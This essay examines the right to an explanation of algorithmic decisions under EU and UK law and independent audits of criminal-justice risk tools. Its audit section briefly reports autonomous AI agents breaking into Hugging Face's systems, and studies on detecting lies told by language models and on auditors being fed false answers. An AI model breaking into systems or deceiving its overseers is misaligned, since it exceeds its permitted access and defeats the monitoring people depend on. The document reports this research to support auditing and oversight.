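The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result. It reasoned from the provision's purpose, much as Selbst and Powles had. Article 22 lets people contest a decision, and they can't do that properly unless they understand the reasons for it. The judges also used Recital 71, which Wachter and colleagues had set aside as non-binding, to help interpret Article 15.

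The controller has to explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because most people could not follow either. Complexity doesn't excuse the controller from explaining. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result. In the bail example, that would mean telling the man how much lower his score would have been without the pending charge.

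In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations as a way around the difficulty of explaining a complex system's internal logic, but still maintained that the GDPR did not require them.

An Austrian law generally denied people access to information whenever disclosure would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule. A company that claims trade secrecy doesn't have to give the disputed information directly to the customer, but it must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the customer may see.

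This standard suits a layperson better than it suits a defence expert. Bliss and colleagues want the defendant to see the mathematics, and the Vienna court's expert wanted CK to be able to check the company's account. A short explanation in plain language allows neither. If the company's explanation is wrong, as it seems to have been in CK's case, someone with more access has to find the error.

The law may also change. Kowalski (2026) reports in *AI Act* that in August 2026 the European Parliament was still considering a separate proposal to amend the GDPR.

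### Why criminal justice is different

Both cases were about credit, and the GDPR does not apply when police, prosecutors, prisons and probation services use data to investigate or prosecute crime or carry out criminal penalties. The Law Enforcement Directive, which the EU adopted alongside the GDPR in 2016, applies instead. Each member state has to write the directive's rules into national law, and the details vary.

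Article 11 of the directive is the counterpart of Article 22. Member states must prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect a person or have an adverse legal effect on them, unless EU or national law authorises such decisions and provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. Article 11 also bans profiling that leads to discrimination on grounds such as race, religion or health.

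The directive gives people a weaker basis for claiming an explanation than the GDPR does. Its article on access lets a person see his own data and learn why the authority holds them, but omits the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved", on which the CJEU based the right to an explanation. Its Recital 38 does mention an explanation, in terms close to Recital 71 of the GDPR. A state may also restrict access to avoid obstructing an investigation or prejudicing the execution of a sentence. Some of this is justified, since a suspect should not be able to use a data request to find out that the police are watching him. The justification is much weaker for a convicted prisoner who already knows that the prison has scored him.

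A lawyer could still argue for an explanation. Articles 11 and 22 both use the words "based solely on automated processing", so the reasoning in *SCHUFA* should apply to Article 11 too. EU law also guarantees an effective remedy in court. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about screening airline passengers for terrorism and serious crime, the CJEU warned that the opacity of artificial intelligence could make it impossible to know why a program had flagged someone, and so deprive that person of an effective remedy. This is probably the strongest European authority for an explanation in criminal justice, but it concerned a different directive and systems that alter their own criteria, which ordinary risk formulas do not do.

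### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act includes an explicit right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, the right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. It applies when a "deployer", the body using the system, bases a decision on the system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person affected by it considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

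For criminal justice, this improves on the older rules because the right applies even when a human makes the final decision, provided that decision is based on the system's output. Annex III includes law enforcement and the administration of justice, and its law enforcement entry covers tools for assessing the risk of reoffending. According to Kowalski, the European Commission's draft guidelines confirm that human involvement doesn't stop a system from being high-risk.

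Other EU or national laws can create exceptions to the right, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. In a manual for an Austrian ministry, the Research Institute - Digital Human Rights Center (2025) notes that Article 86 gives no detailed instructions on how to comply. It is also uncertain which risk tools count as AI. The Commission's guidelines exclude some simple prediction methods from the definition, so a short published formula such as OxRec might fall outside the Act.

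Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, along with most of the Act. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law that took effect six days earlier, postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that determine which Annex III systems are high-risk. On the most natural reading, no system yet has the legal status that Article 86 requires, so a person can't rely on it yet. No court has decided the point.

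The Act will apply to systems already in use by December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the same 2030 deadline. A prisoner whom Catalonia scores with the present version of RisCanvi may therefore have to wait almost four years for the Act to apply.

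### The United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and put the rules for police, prisons and probation in Part 3 of its Data Protection Act 2018. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the provisions on automated decisions in both, with effect from February 2026.

The old law banned significant decisions based solely on automated processing unless an exception applied. The new law generally allows them if the controller provides safeguards, but keeps a stricter rule for decisions that use sensitive data such as race, health or biometrics. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

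The safeguards require the controller to give the person information about the decision and let him make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The law doesn't use the word "explanation" here, and British courts don't have to follow *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, though they may take it into account. Police and prisons can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, as long as a human reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

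Few risk assessments will trigger any of this. With OASys, a court or the Parole Board makes the decision, so it would be hard to argue that no human was meaningfully involved, even if everyone deferred to the score.

### What a prisoner could demand today

Suppose a prison rates a man as high risk, and the rating counts against him when he applies for parole.

In an EU country, a person whom a formula has rated high risk can ask for the data behind the score and have factual errors corrected. If the authority refuses them access, they can ask the national data protection regulator to check on their behalf. If no human took the decision, they can demand that one does. Unless national law is more generous, they have no clear right to be told why the formula rated them high risk, and would have to argue for one from Recital 38 of the Law Enforcement Directive and the right to an effective remedy.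 What they can find out may depend more on what has been published than on the directive. For example, a Dutch prisoner can look up the published cut-offs for OxRec.

In England, he can make a similar request for his OASys entries, subject to exemptions, and ask the prison to correct them. An assessor's opinion that he is impulsive is harder to correct than a wrongly recorded conviction. The Parole Board must give him written reasons. The older law on fairness may help him more than data protection law. In *Duggan* (1993), the High Court held that prisoners in the highest security category were entitled to the gist of the reports about them and to the reasons for the decision. A lawyer could argue that when a report relies on a score, its gist includes the main facts that raised the score.

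The United States has no general data protection law like the GDPR, so a prisoner refused parole there would rely on the Constitution and the rules of his own prison system. Where state law gives prisoners a real expectation of parole, the Supreme Court requires that they get a chance to be heard and the reasons for any refusal (*Greenholtz*, 1979; *Swarthout v. Cooke*, 2011). "High risk of reoffending" might be reason enough, and the parole board would not have to say how the risk-assessment tool arrived at it. By contrast, when a bank refuses someone a credit card, federal law entitles that person to the specific reasons.

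The PATTERN tool helps determine whether a federal prisoner can use the credits he earns toward earlier release. The Bureau of Prisons publishes the scoring sheets, so he can at least add up his own points and compare the total with the official one.

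## Edwards and Veale's argument against relying on explanations

While lawyers were still debating whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, Edwards and Veale (2017) asked in *Slave to the Algorithm* whether people should want one. They concluded that the search for such a right might be "at best distracting" and at worst might encourage what they called a transparency fallacy, the illusion that a right to information is itself a remedy.

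Edwards and Veale wrote about complex machine learning systems, so their technical points apply far more to Durham's HART than to a points score like the PSA. Their points about the law, what ordinary people have the means to do, and harm to groups apply to both.

### What the injured person wants

Edwards and Veale start with the scandals that had shaped public opinion about algorithms. According to one story, now something of a legend, the American supermarket Target worked out from a teenager's shopping that she was pregnant, and sent her related offers before her father knew. In another case, Google's photo app labelled black people as gorillas. The people affected wished these things had not happened, and an explanation would have done little for them. A Spaniard named Costeja González took Google to the EU's highest court to make it stop showing an old newspaper page about a debt he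 had long since repaid. He won, and apparently never cared why the search engine had ranked the page so high.

Edwards and Veale accept that explanations are more useful for challenging some decisions than others, and one of their examples is an automated system that wrongly refuses someone bail. This is a large concession for criminal justice. Loomis challenged the secrecy of the weights to get a new sentencing hearing, and a prisoner with a false gang label wants it removed. People in their position need an explanation to help them get the decision reversed, and it is little use to them unless somebody has the power to reverse it.

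People also often manage without explanations. A house buyer may not understand the legal work, but relies on the solicitor's law degree, membership of a professional body and insurance. Edwards and Veale later suggest similar assurances for algorithms.

### Why advisory scores escape the rule

Edwards and Veale found many gaps in the legal right, and the one that matters most for criminal justice comes from the word "solely". The GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing, while the American risk scores that had caused the most alarm were "at least nominally advisory". A judge always made the decision, but in practice might defer to the score, because people tend to rely too much (or sometimes too little) on a computer's output. The European Commission had already warned in 1992 that a computer's result looks so objective that an official may give it too much weight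 and abdicate responsibility.

They also found a circularity in the GDPR's stricter rules for automated decisions based on sensitive data such as race. These rules might support a claim to an explanation, but a person has to know that the system used race before she can invoke them. Their example is the Harvard researcher Latanya Sweeney, who searched for 2,184 names associated with different races and recorded the advertisements Google showed. On one of the two websites she tested, a name associated with black people was 25% more likely to bring up an advertisement suggesting an arrest record. The system may have held no data on race, only ordinary data that together served as a proxy for it, and she would have needed something like an explanation to find out. A defendant who suspects that an algorithm uses his postcode as a proxy for his race has the same problem.

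### Explaining the model and explaining the case

Edwards and Veale distinguish two kinds of explanation that someone who qualifies for one could receive. A model-centric explanation gives everyone the same general facts about the model: its purpose and type, the data its developers trained it on, how they tested it, how often it errs on new cases, and roughly how its inputs affect its outputs. The OxRec entry in the Dutch register is mostly of this kind. A subject-centric explanation describes how the model behaves around one person's data.

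General facts about a complex model are of limited use to an individual because the number of possible cases grows exponentially with the number of variables, which statisticians call the curse of dimensionality. If each of HART's 34 predictors had only two possible values, they could combine in 2³⁴, or about 17 billion, ways. No summary could describe them all and stay readable. It is often easier to describe the small region around one person, and Edwards and Veale list four ways to do it:

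- A sensitivity-based explanation tells him which changes to his data would have changed the result. Counterfactual explanations, such as "you would have been rated moderate with one fewer arrest", belong here.
- A case-based explanation tells him which people in the training data most resemble him.
- A demographic-based explanation describes the people who received the same result as he did.
- A performance-based explanation tells him how confident the model is about him, and whether it misclassifies people like him more or less often than average.

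Most discussion has concentrated on sensitivity-based explanations, but a defence lawyer might find performance-based ones more useful. If the tool is wrong unusually often about people like her client, the judge has a reason to discount the score. Case-based explanations would be difficult to give in a prison, because staff could not say much about the most similar prisoners without revealing their records.

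Edwards and Veale use a diagram to show that even a subject-centric explanation can disappoint. It plots applicants, perhaps for a loan, by two variables, x and y. Ticks mark the people the model accepts and crosses mark those it rejects, with a winding dotted line between them. One rejected applicant can see fairly clearly how to be accepted. He needs to increase x, and he will cross the line sooner if he also increases y. Another is in a small pocket of rejection and could get out by raising or lowering either variable. Each of those answers is true, but together they don't help him understand why he was rejected. He will want to know why the pocket exists, which is a question about the model as a whole.

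The second applicant's equivalent in a prison would be a man who learns that either more or fewer previous arrests would have lowered his risk rating. He could reasonably conclude that the tool was arbitrary. A points score with a single cut-off can't produce this result, because more of any one factor always moves the total in the same direction.

### Many variables and unusual people

Edwards and Veale argue that explanations work best when a model has few inputs and combines them simply. Models with more inputs often predict better, so Edwards and Veale expected a trade-off between performance and explanation. Other researchers dispute that trade-off.

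A decision based on many inputs can sometimes still be explained. A photograph contains thousands of pixels, yet a viewer can see at a glance which part of it mattered. Inputs that mean nothing to a person are a harder problem. LinkedIn has claimed to hold over 100,000 variables on each user, and a website can record how long someone takes to click or what they type and then delete. Even a perfectly accurate list of the variables that decided a person's case might not tell them anything. Criminal risk tools don't work like this at present, but the British proposal to analyse offenders' behaviour patterns would bring them closer.

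The people who ask for explanations may be those whose results are hardest to explain. They have often received a result that seemed odd to them, and Edwards and Veale suspected that many of them really are unusual compared with the people in the training data. Most subject-centric methods replace part of the complex model with a simpler one, which may explain unusual people's results poorly, just as a straight line drawn through scattered points captures the trend but misses the outliers.

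To use invented numbers, suppose a simplified explanation matches the model for 950 of 1,000 prisoners, and 100 prisoners ask for one. If the 50 mismatches fall at random, about five of those who ask will get a wrong account. If 30 of the mismatches fall among those who ask, 30 will, though the explanation's fidelity across the whole prison is still 95%. Edwards and Veale had no data on which case is more realistic, and wrote, "We lack empirical research in this area." It is a plausible guess that mismatches are more common among people who ask, so anyone who measures fidelity should check it separately for the people who complain.

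### The transparency fallacy

Edwards and Veale's next objection would hold even if the explanations were good. They compare the right to an explanation with consent on the internet. A website links to its privacy policy and asks the user to tick a box. Few people read the policy, nobody can negotiate it, and the company can change it later. The tick is supposed to show that the user chose freely, but it mainly legitimizes the company's use of the data.

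Edwards and Veale expected explanations to fail as consent had, because most people are "too time-poor, resource-poor, and lacking in the necessary expertise" to use them. Explanations could be worse than consent in one respect, since they may not mean much even to a person with plenty of time and skill. In a shorter sequel, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they say that few ordinary people use the existing right to ask an organisation what data it holds about them, and that it works mainly for journalists and for insiders who know how the organisation handles data. They give no figures, but it would be surprising if prisoners, who have less money and less access to advice than most people, did better.

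The comparison with consent is inexact because ticking a consent box gives a company a permission it might otherwise lack, whereas a prisoner who receives a useless explanation gives nothing up. He is worse off if a court then treats the explanation as proof that he was able to defend himself. Something like that happened to Loomis, when the Supreme Court of Wisconsin counted his chance to check 21 answers as a chance to check the score.

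A right can also help people who never use it. CK's dispute over a phone contract settled what companies across the EU must explain, but she needed a court and its expert to get that result.

### Individual rights and harm to groups

A prisoner could not learn from an explanation of his own score whether a tool was fair to people like him, even with unlimited time and a statistician's help. Suppose a prison truthfully tells a black prisoner that two missed court dates raised his score. He would get the same explanation whether the tool wrongly labelled black prisoners high risk as often as white prisoners or twice as often. To find out which, someone would need the scores of many prisoners and a record of who went on to reoffend.

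Edwards and Veale see a mismatch between the problem and the law. Algorithms sort people into groups, and the harm often falls on a group. Data protection law grew out of human rights law, so it gives rights to individuals, and most European countries had no equivalent of the American class action, which lets a group sue together. In the sequel, they add that disclosing a model's inputs and weights might not reveal bias either. Developers rarely write bias into a system on purpose, and researchers struggle to find it even when they have the whole dataset.

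Other individual rights in the GDPR have the same weakness. A person can sometimes have her data erased, but removing one record would hardly change a trained model, so a whole group would have to withdraw together to have much effect. She can sometimes take her data to a rival company whose model she prefers. This does not help a prisoner because, as Edwards and Veale say, it is hard to see how competing suppliers could emerge in criminal justice.

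### What explanations can still do

Edwards and Veale argue that complex models cannot be explained "effectively in their entirety", though they thought partial explanations were improving. Readers sometimes mistake this for the broader claim that nobody can explain a neural network. In the authors' version of the sequel, Edwards and Veale go further and say that meaningful information about an algorithm's logic is "more technically possible than commonly thought", and that this makes the transparency fallacy worse. Presumably people are more likely to mistake an explanation for a remedy when it is convincing than when it is obviously bad.

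Some philosophers are more sceptical than Edwards and Veale. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that people's reasons for wanting explanations call for something "difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems". Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg deny that there is a general right to explanation. According to MINT Research's summary, *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, they consider such a right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

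Edwards and Veale were most hopeful about explanations that people can explore. Some credit websites already let customers enter different answers and see how their score might change. A prison could similarly let a prisoner see how finishing a course would affect his rating. They cited a 1987 experiment in which explanations tied to the user's own case helped people complete a task far better than general ones, although both provided the same amount of information. The task was a computer-assisted search, which is very different from a parole hearing.

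Edwards and Veale also distinguish two ways to produce an explanation. With a decompositional method, an analyst looks inside the model and explains it from its weights, trees or neurons. This is easy for a regression. Developers can train a random forest to produce a score for each variable's importance, and Durham's police publicised these scores for HART. Deep neural networks need special methods. With a pedagogical method, the analyst doesn't look inside the model, but feeds it many slightly different cases and fits a simpler model to the results.

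Edwards and Veale liked pedagogical methods because these methods might get around trade secrecy. An expert for Loomis could have entered his answers into COMPAS, changed them one at a time and reported which changes lowered his score. Northpointe would have had to let the expert run the software, but could have kept the weights secret.

This compromise is less promising for simple formulas than for complex models. If a tool adds up n weighted answers and reports the exact total, an expert can recover the formula with only n + 1 queries, one to set a baseline and one for each answer she changes. She will need more if the tool reports only rounded scores. A company whose product is a secret weighted sum therefore has almost as much reason to refuse queries as to refuse disclosure. Researchers have since tested the separate question of how faithful pedagogical explanations are to complex models.

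### What they would do instead

Edwards and Veale wanted to put less effort into giving individuals rights on demand and more into building better systems and having expert bodies examine them. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* separates substantive fairness, which includes accuracy and non-discrimination, from procedural fairness, which includes the right to an explanation. In those terms, Edwards and Veale thought the debate had focused on procedural fairness, even though the scandals were mostly about substantive fairness.

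The GDPR already contained some of the tools. It requires controllers to design systems to protect people's rights from the start, for example by collecting only the data they need. Before any high-risk processing, a controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks and how it will reduce them. Edwards and Veale expected most machine learning systems to need one. If the risk remains high, the controller must consult the regulator, which can ban the system. Fines for breaking the GDPR can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

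Few scholars seem to have connected the design duty with explanations. Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, reports finding no earlier study of the right to an explanation in relation to that duty. Edwards and Veale had recommended the duty nine years earlier, but mainly as an alternative to the right.

For outside scrutiny, Edwards and Veale looked to regulators, campaign groups and other expert bodies, which could examine a system's accuracy, bias and integrity as a whole. American scholars had proposed a "neutral data arbiter" to investigate complaints, and an algorithms agency modelled on the agency that approves medicines. Edwards and Veale replied that Europe already had such arbiters in its data protection authorities, but these were short of money and technical staff.

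Certification was the other main proposal. The GDPR encourages voluntary schemes, and Edwards and Veale describe three things that a certifier could examine:

- the software's design, including how its developers built it and what expertise they had
- its measured performance, against requirements that someone can monitor, such as a maximum error rate
- the whole decision process, including the people who use the software and the setting in which they use it.

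OxRec might have passed audits of its design and performance, but only someone examining the whole process would have caught the Dutch probation service misapplying its formula.

Standards could also differ between sectors, so recidivism tools could have their own, just as environmental labels have different rules for different crops. But the Law Enforcement Directive includes design duties and impact assessments and has no provisions on certification, so a certification scheme for criminal justice would need another legal basis.

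Edwards and Veale had serious doubts about these alternatives. Voluntary privacy seals had a bad record, and certifiers could come to serve the interests of the companies they certified. Impact assessments might produce paperwork without changing any system, which they called "a happy vision for more form-filling jobs and ticked boxes". Their case for the alternatives is also much thinner than their case against explanations. The GDPR had not yet come into effect, so they could hardly show that impact assessments improved algorithms.

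### What the 2018 sequel adds

In the sequel, Edwards and Veale are more favourable to individual rights, which they say in the abstract "deserve a firm place in the toolbox". The article describes France's Digital Republic Act, which avoids the problem with advisory scores because it covers systems that only advise an official. Under the Act, a person affected by an administrative decision can ask how far an algorithm contributed to it, what data the algorithm used and where they came from, what operations it carried out, and which parameters it applied to their case, with the weights where appropriate. The Act doesn't cover private companies or some areas such as national security, and since it concerns administrative decisions, a defendant could not use it to challenge a judge's sentence.

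Edwards and Veale also look for ways to spare individuals the work. The GDPR lets a person authorise an organisation to complain on their behalf, and it lets each country allow organisations to act without being asked. A campaign group with that power could monitor a whole sector. Germany planned to grant this power, but the British government was unwilling.

Edwards and Veale also considered British courts, which can review whether a public body has acted lawfully. They found no reported British case in which a court had ordered the disclosure of a decision system's source code. They did find a 1993 Scottish case about compensation for land that a council had compulsorily bought. The tribunal doubted a figure from a computer system because nobody had shown how the system calculated it. It didn't ask to see the workings, and gave the figure no weight. A sentencing judge could likewise give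 no weight to an unexplained risk score.

Edwards and Veale proposed secure depositories where outsiders could examine models and data, so that courts would worry less about exposing personal data and trade secrets. National statistics offices already let researchers analyse sensitive records in rooms with no network connection. The order that let Corey Pickett's expert inspect TrueAllele was similar, but it covered only one defendant. A depository could also serve campaign groups and researchers.

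The sequel also recommends combining data protection assessments with equality assessments, because British public bodies have a legal duty to consider how their policies affect people of different races and sexes. A later case supports this. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over its use of facial recognition, partly because its data protection assessment was deficient and it had never properly checked whether the software was biased. Ed Bridges, whose face the police had probably scanned in the street, brought the case with help from the campaign group Liberty and won without an explanation of how the software worked.

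### Replies from defenders of the right

The law professor Margot Kaminski reviewed the 2017 article for Jotwell, an online journal that recommends legal scholarship. She praised it for showing that much more of the GDPR applied to algorithms than the argument over explanations suggested. But she objected to its "almost offhand dismissal of individualized transparency" and wished it had a different title. She argued that the companies concerned partly control impact assessments and certification, so without some public oversight they could capture the system. She also argued that explanations help to make decisions legitimate and show respect for the people affected.

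"Offhand" seems harsh for an article that spends so many pages on how explanations could work. Kaminski is right, though, that Edwards and Veale say little about dignity. She also noticed a more practical omission, which is that they discuss the rights to erase and move data but not the right to correct it. The right to correct data may be the most useful of the three in criminal justice, since much of what goes into a risk score is an official's record of a person's past. In a later essay, *The Right to Explanation, Explained*, Kaminski (2019) treats the right to an explanation as one part of a larger system of accountability, and says the dispute over whether the right exists has obscured the rest.

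Selbst and Powles disagree more fundamentally. They include Edwards and Veale among the scholars who had adopted a distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. They consider this distinction misleading and trace it to Wachter and colleagues. A trained model generally gives the same output for the same inputs, so a complete account of the system, together with one person's data, also explains that person's result.

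This is true of the PSA, where the scoring sheet and the nine answers are all anyone needs. But a person could use a neural network's million weights to reproduce his result and still not understand it. Edwards and Veale's distinction is about what a person can understand, so the criticism does not refute it. They also disagreed with Wachter and colleagues about timing, because anyone with access to a model can get a subject-centric explanation before the decision as well as after it.

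The two sides disagree more about discrimination. Selbst and Powles say an explanation should at least let a person work out whether she has a discrimination claim. If Edwards and Veale are right about group harms, no account of a single case can reliably do that. An explanation that met this standard would have to include the tool's results for other people, which would make it more like an audit.

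Edwards and Veale think that if complex models are hard to explain, people should rely less on explanations. But Selbst and Powles say that if a technology can't provide what the law requires, nobody can lawfully use it. For sentencing and parole, Selbst and Powles seem to have the stronger argument, since courts can use simple formulas instead of neural networks.

### What later judgments changed

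Edwards and Veale called the GDPR's text "shaky foundations" for a right to an explanation across the EU. Courts have since found such a right in Article 15, which Edwards and Veale thought more promising than Article 22. Mostowy (2022) cites a March 2021 ruling in which an Amsterdam court relied on Article 15 to require the ride-hailing company Ola to explain the logic behind an automated decision. The CJEU confirmed the right for the whole EU in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

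Edwards and Veale also doubted whether a model's output was a "decision", since it is only an estimate for someone else to act on. The court in *SCHUFA* later held that it can be one if it largely determines what happens next. Edwards and Veale blamed trade secrecy for the public's neglect of the older version of the right. A company can still claim secrecy, but a regulator or court now decides how much it may withhold.

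Their point about advisory scores has lasted better. They argued that Article 15 might cover partly automated decisions, and neither CJEU judgment settled whether it does. Both judgments interpret the GDPR, which doesn't cover criminal justice. Article 86 of the AI Act, like the French law, covers advisory systems, but people probably can't use it yet.

Since 2023, EU countries have had to let approved organisations bring group claims on behalf of consumers, including over breaches of the GDPR. This does not help prisoners whom a risk tool has scored wrongly, because they are not the prison's consumers.

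## The case for independent audit and certification

People often trust things they cannot explain. Doctors still don't fully know how lithium treats bipolar disorder, but they prescribe it because trials showed that it works and medicines regulators checked the results. Passengers board aircraft without reading the flight-control software, because an aviation authority has approved the design. Investors who will never see a company's ledgers rely on an auditor's opinion of its accounts. In each case, a qualified outsider has examined the evidence and could have withheld approval. Supporters of auditing want the same for risk scores. A defendant might still not understand the formula, but he would know that somebody competent had tested it.

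An auditor can also find patterns that no defendant can see. Suppose that, among prisoners who never reoffend, a tool wrongly labels 30% of white prisoners and 40% of black prisoners as high risk. A lawyer who collected 50 such cases from each group would expect 15 wrong labels in one and 20 in the other. Even if the tool treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap of five or more about one time in three, so her figures would prove little. An auditor with 1,000 such cases from each group would expect 300 and 400 wrong labels, and chance would almost never produce a gap that large. The auditor has to do this only once, and the result helps prisoners who never complain. That answers much of Edwards and Veale's worry about people who lack the time or skill to use their rights.

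The comparison between risk tools and aircraft is weakest in how errors come to light. Plane crashes are public, and investigators find out why they happened. If a judge detains a man who would have committed no offence, nobody learns that the tool was wrong about him. Auditors must therefore rely heavily on records of people whom judges released. Aviation and medicines regulators can also keep a product off the market, but hardly anyone has that power over risk tools.

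### Who examines the system, and on whose terms

People use the word "audit" for several different exercises:

- In an internal review, a developer or agency checks its own system. Its staff know the system best and can fix faults early, but outsiders have only their word for the result.
- In a paid external audit, the organisation hires outsiders and gives them access.
- In an inspection, a public authority examines the system under its legal powers, as the Dutch justice inspectorate did with the probation service's algorithms.
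- In an adversarial audit, journalists, campaigners or researchers test a system without the owner's consent, using whatever they can obtain. ProPublica examined COMPAS this way in 2016, with records from a Florida county.

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which draws on its authors' experience of auditing hiring software, defines "audit" more strictly. It counts an outside contractor's work as an internal audit unless there are firm safeguards against conflicts of interest. It also excludes tests by outsiders who lack adequate access, though it accepts that such tests can expose faults. This definition seems too narrow, since journalists turned the question of racial bias in COMPAS into a public controversy without Northpointe's cooperation.

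Certification is one possible result of an examination. An auditor can describe a system's faults and leave the reader to weigh them, but a certifier has to say whether the system meets a standard. As Edwards and Veale pointed out, a certificate can cover the software's design, its performance or the whole decision process, so anyone relying on one has to check which of these it covers.

### An audit from start to finish

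When a prison service commissions an audit of the tool that rates prisoners for parole, the auditors first agree which version of the tool, which prisoners and which years to examine, and whether to include the staff who enter the answers. An organisation under scrutiny often has reason to keep this scope small. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the investigation after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The only external investigators were three researchers, who had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

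Next, the auditors need a standard precise enough that any two of them would agree on whether a tool passes. "Accurate and fair" is too vague for that. The 2024 framework calls for published criteria that an auditor can verify from evidence. For example, a criterion might require that two trained officers who assess the same prisoner separately put him in the same risk band at least nine times in ten. The choice of that figure is partly political, so a legislature or regulator has a better claim to make it than the auditor or the vendor.

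The prison service then gives the auditors access to whatever the tests require, such as a spreadsheet of old scores or the tool's code. The auditors can run the tests themselves or check tests that the service has already run. Checking is cheaper and suits an organisation with dozens of algorithms, but it makes rubber-stamping more likely. Under the framework, auditors therefore verify the evidence, for example by watching someone repeat a calculation.

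In an audit of this kind, the auditors must decide whether the tool meets each criterion and whether it passes overall, whereas an impact assessment can end with a list of risks. Some of the auditors' work is arithmetic, but they may also have to judge whether, for example, records of 80 women are enough to support any conclusion about women.

The published report should give the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and the auditors' opinion. The prison service may see a draft to correct factual errors and important omissions. In practice, most algorithm auditors publish neither their results nor their procedures, often because they have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients.

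Finally, a failed audit has to have consequences, because otherwise prisoners are no better off for it. In the framework, the auditor issues a certificate recording whether the system passed or failed. If a parole tool fails, the prison service could suspend it, the parole board could stop considering its scores, or prisoners could get a fresh assessment.

### What each kind of access allows

An outsider who has only published information can criticise a tool's choice of factors and, if the weights are public, recalculate scores, but she can't tell how often the tool is wrong about the people it rates.

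An auditor who can query the tool can enter invented people who differ only in, say, their postcode, and compare the results. Goyal and colleagues tested how much such an auditor would gain from also seeing inside the model. They trained 1,650 small classifiers (models that sort cases into two categories) on artificial data, then trained a separate neural network, acting as the auditor, to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the auditing network was fairly large, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced its average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the classifier's internal layers reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03.

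The classifiers had only five inputs, so these figures are weak evidence of the size of the effect in a real court tool. The explanation probably still applies: a gap between average outputs can be measured from a large enough sample of outputs.

Access to a model's internals matters much more if its owner might give auditors false answers. In a second experiment, Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who answers some queries with the model's response to a different person. Auditors who saw only the final yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance at spotting the false answers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, seeing the model's raw score improved auditors' average performance by 0.08, the layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. If the tool is a points score instead, an auditor who has the weights can recalculate the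 result.

Language models are harder to audit. Goyal and colleagues also trained detectors to recognise lies told by four large language models. Detectors trained on the text of 3,000 replies scored 0.90, while detectors trained on only 100 replies scored 0.92 when they also had access to one internal layer. With full access and all the data, detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie in their training data but only 0.67 on other kinds. The training lies came from models instructed to deceive, which is quite different from a model inventing a detail in a police summary. Still, a drop that large is a reason to distrust a certificate of truthfulness based on one type of test.

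None of these experiments required data on what people did later, but an auditor needs such data to find out how often a parole tool wrongly labels people high risk. The records must link each person's score to later arrests or convictions, and include race and sex. Access to these records is probably the most valuable kind for criminal justice, and an auditor without them cannot measure this error rate even with all the code.

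Some faults come from the people using the tool, and an auditor has to observe or interview them to find out why. Officers may adjust answers to fit the risk band they expected, or a judge may always follow the score. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, borrow a distinction from accounting between an audit, which checks results, and assurance, which also examines how an organisation produced them. Their method includes set interview questions for everyone from managers to the people affected, and a rubric for grading each stage of a system's life. They tried the method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about the method. They found early signs that it identifies problems, but did not try to show that better procedures lead to better systems.

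### What reformers have proposed

The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, set up a commission on algorithms in criminal justice. The commission held four public evidence sessions, heard from 75 experts and received about 80 written submissions, according to the Law Society's *Algorithm use in the criminal justice system report*. The commission's 2019 report, which Michael Veale drafted, called for better oversight, clearer rules on fairness and data protection, and more openness about what public bodies buy.

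In March 2022, a House of Lords committee described "a new Wild West" in which public bodies often knew little about the systems they were buying, as Law Society of Scotland's *Peers warn of risks from unregulated justice system AI* (2022) reports. The committee wanted a national body to set scientific standards and award a "kitemark", a British mark of quality, to tools that met them. It also called for a mandatory register of algorithms, compulsory training for users and a duty of candour on the police. The government replied that June that existing law and oversight were largely adequate, and it did not take up the national body or the mandatory register. It later partly reversed its position by promising a register for police AI.

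The Partnership on AI, a coalition of technology companies, universities and charities, set out ten requirements for risk assessment tools in American criminal justice. *Requirement 10* calls on each jurisdiction to publish a periodic independent review of every tool it uses. An outside body would oversee the reviews, with members including statisticians, judges, prosecutors, public defenders, and people who are or have been in prison. The reviews must be local because crime, policing and the habits of judges vary from place to place. When some coalition members tried to assess California's pretrial legislation, they could not find adequate data on who was in detention. The requirement therefore also asks legislatures that mandate or buy a tool to pay for collecting the data.

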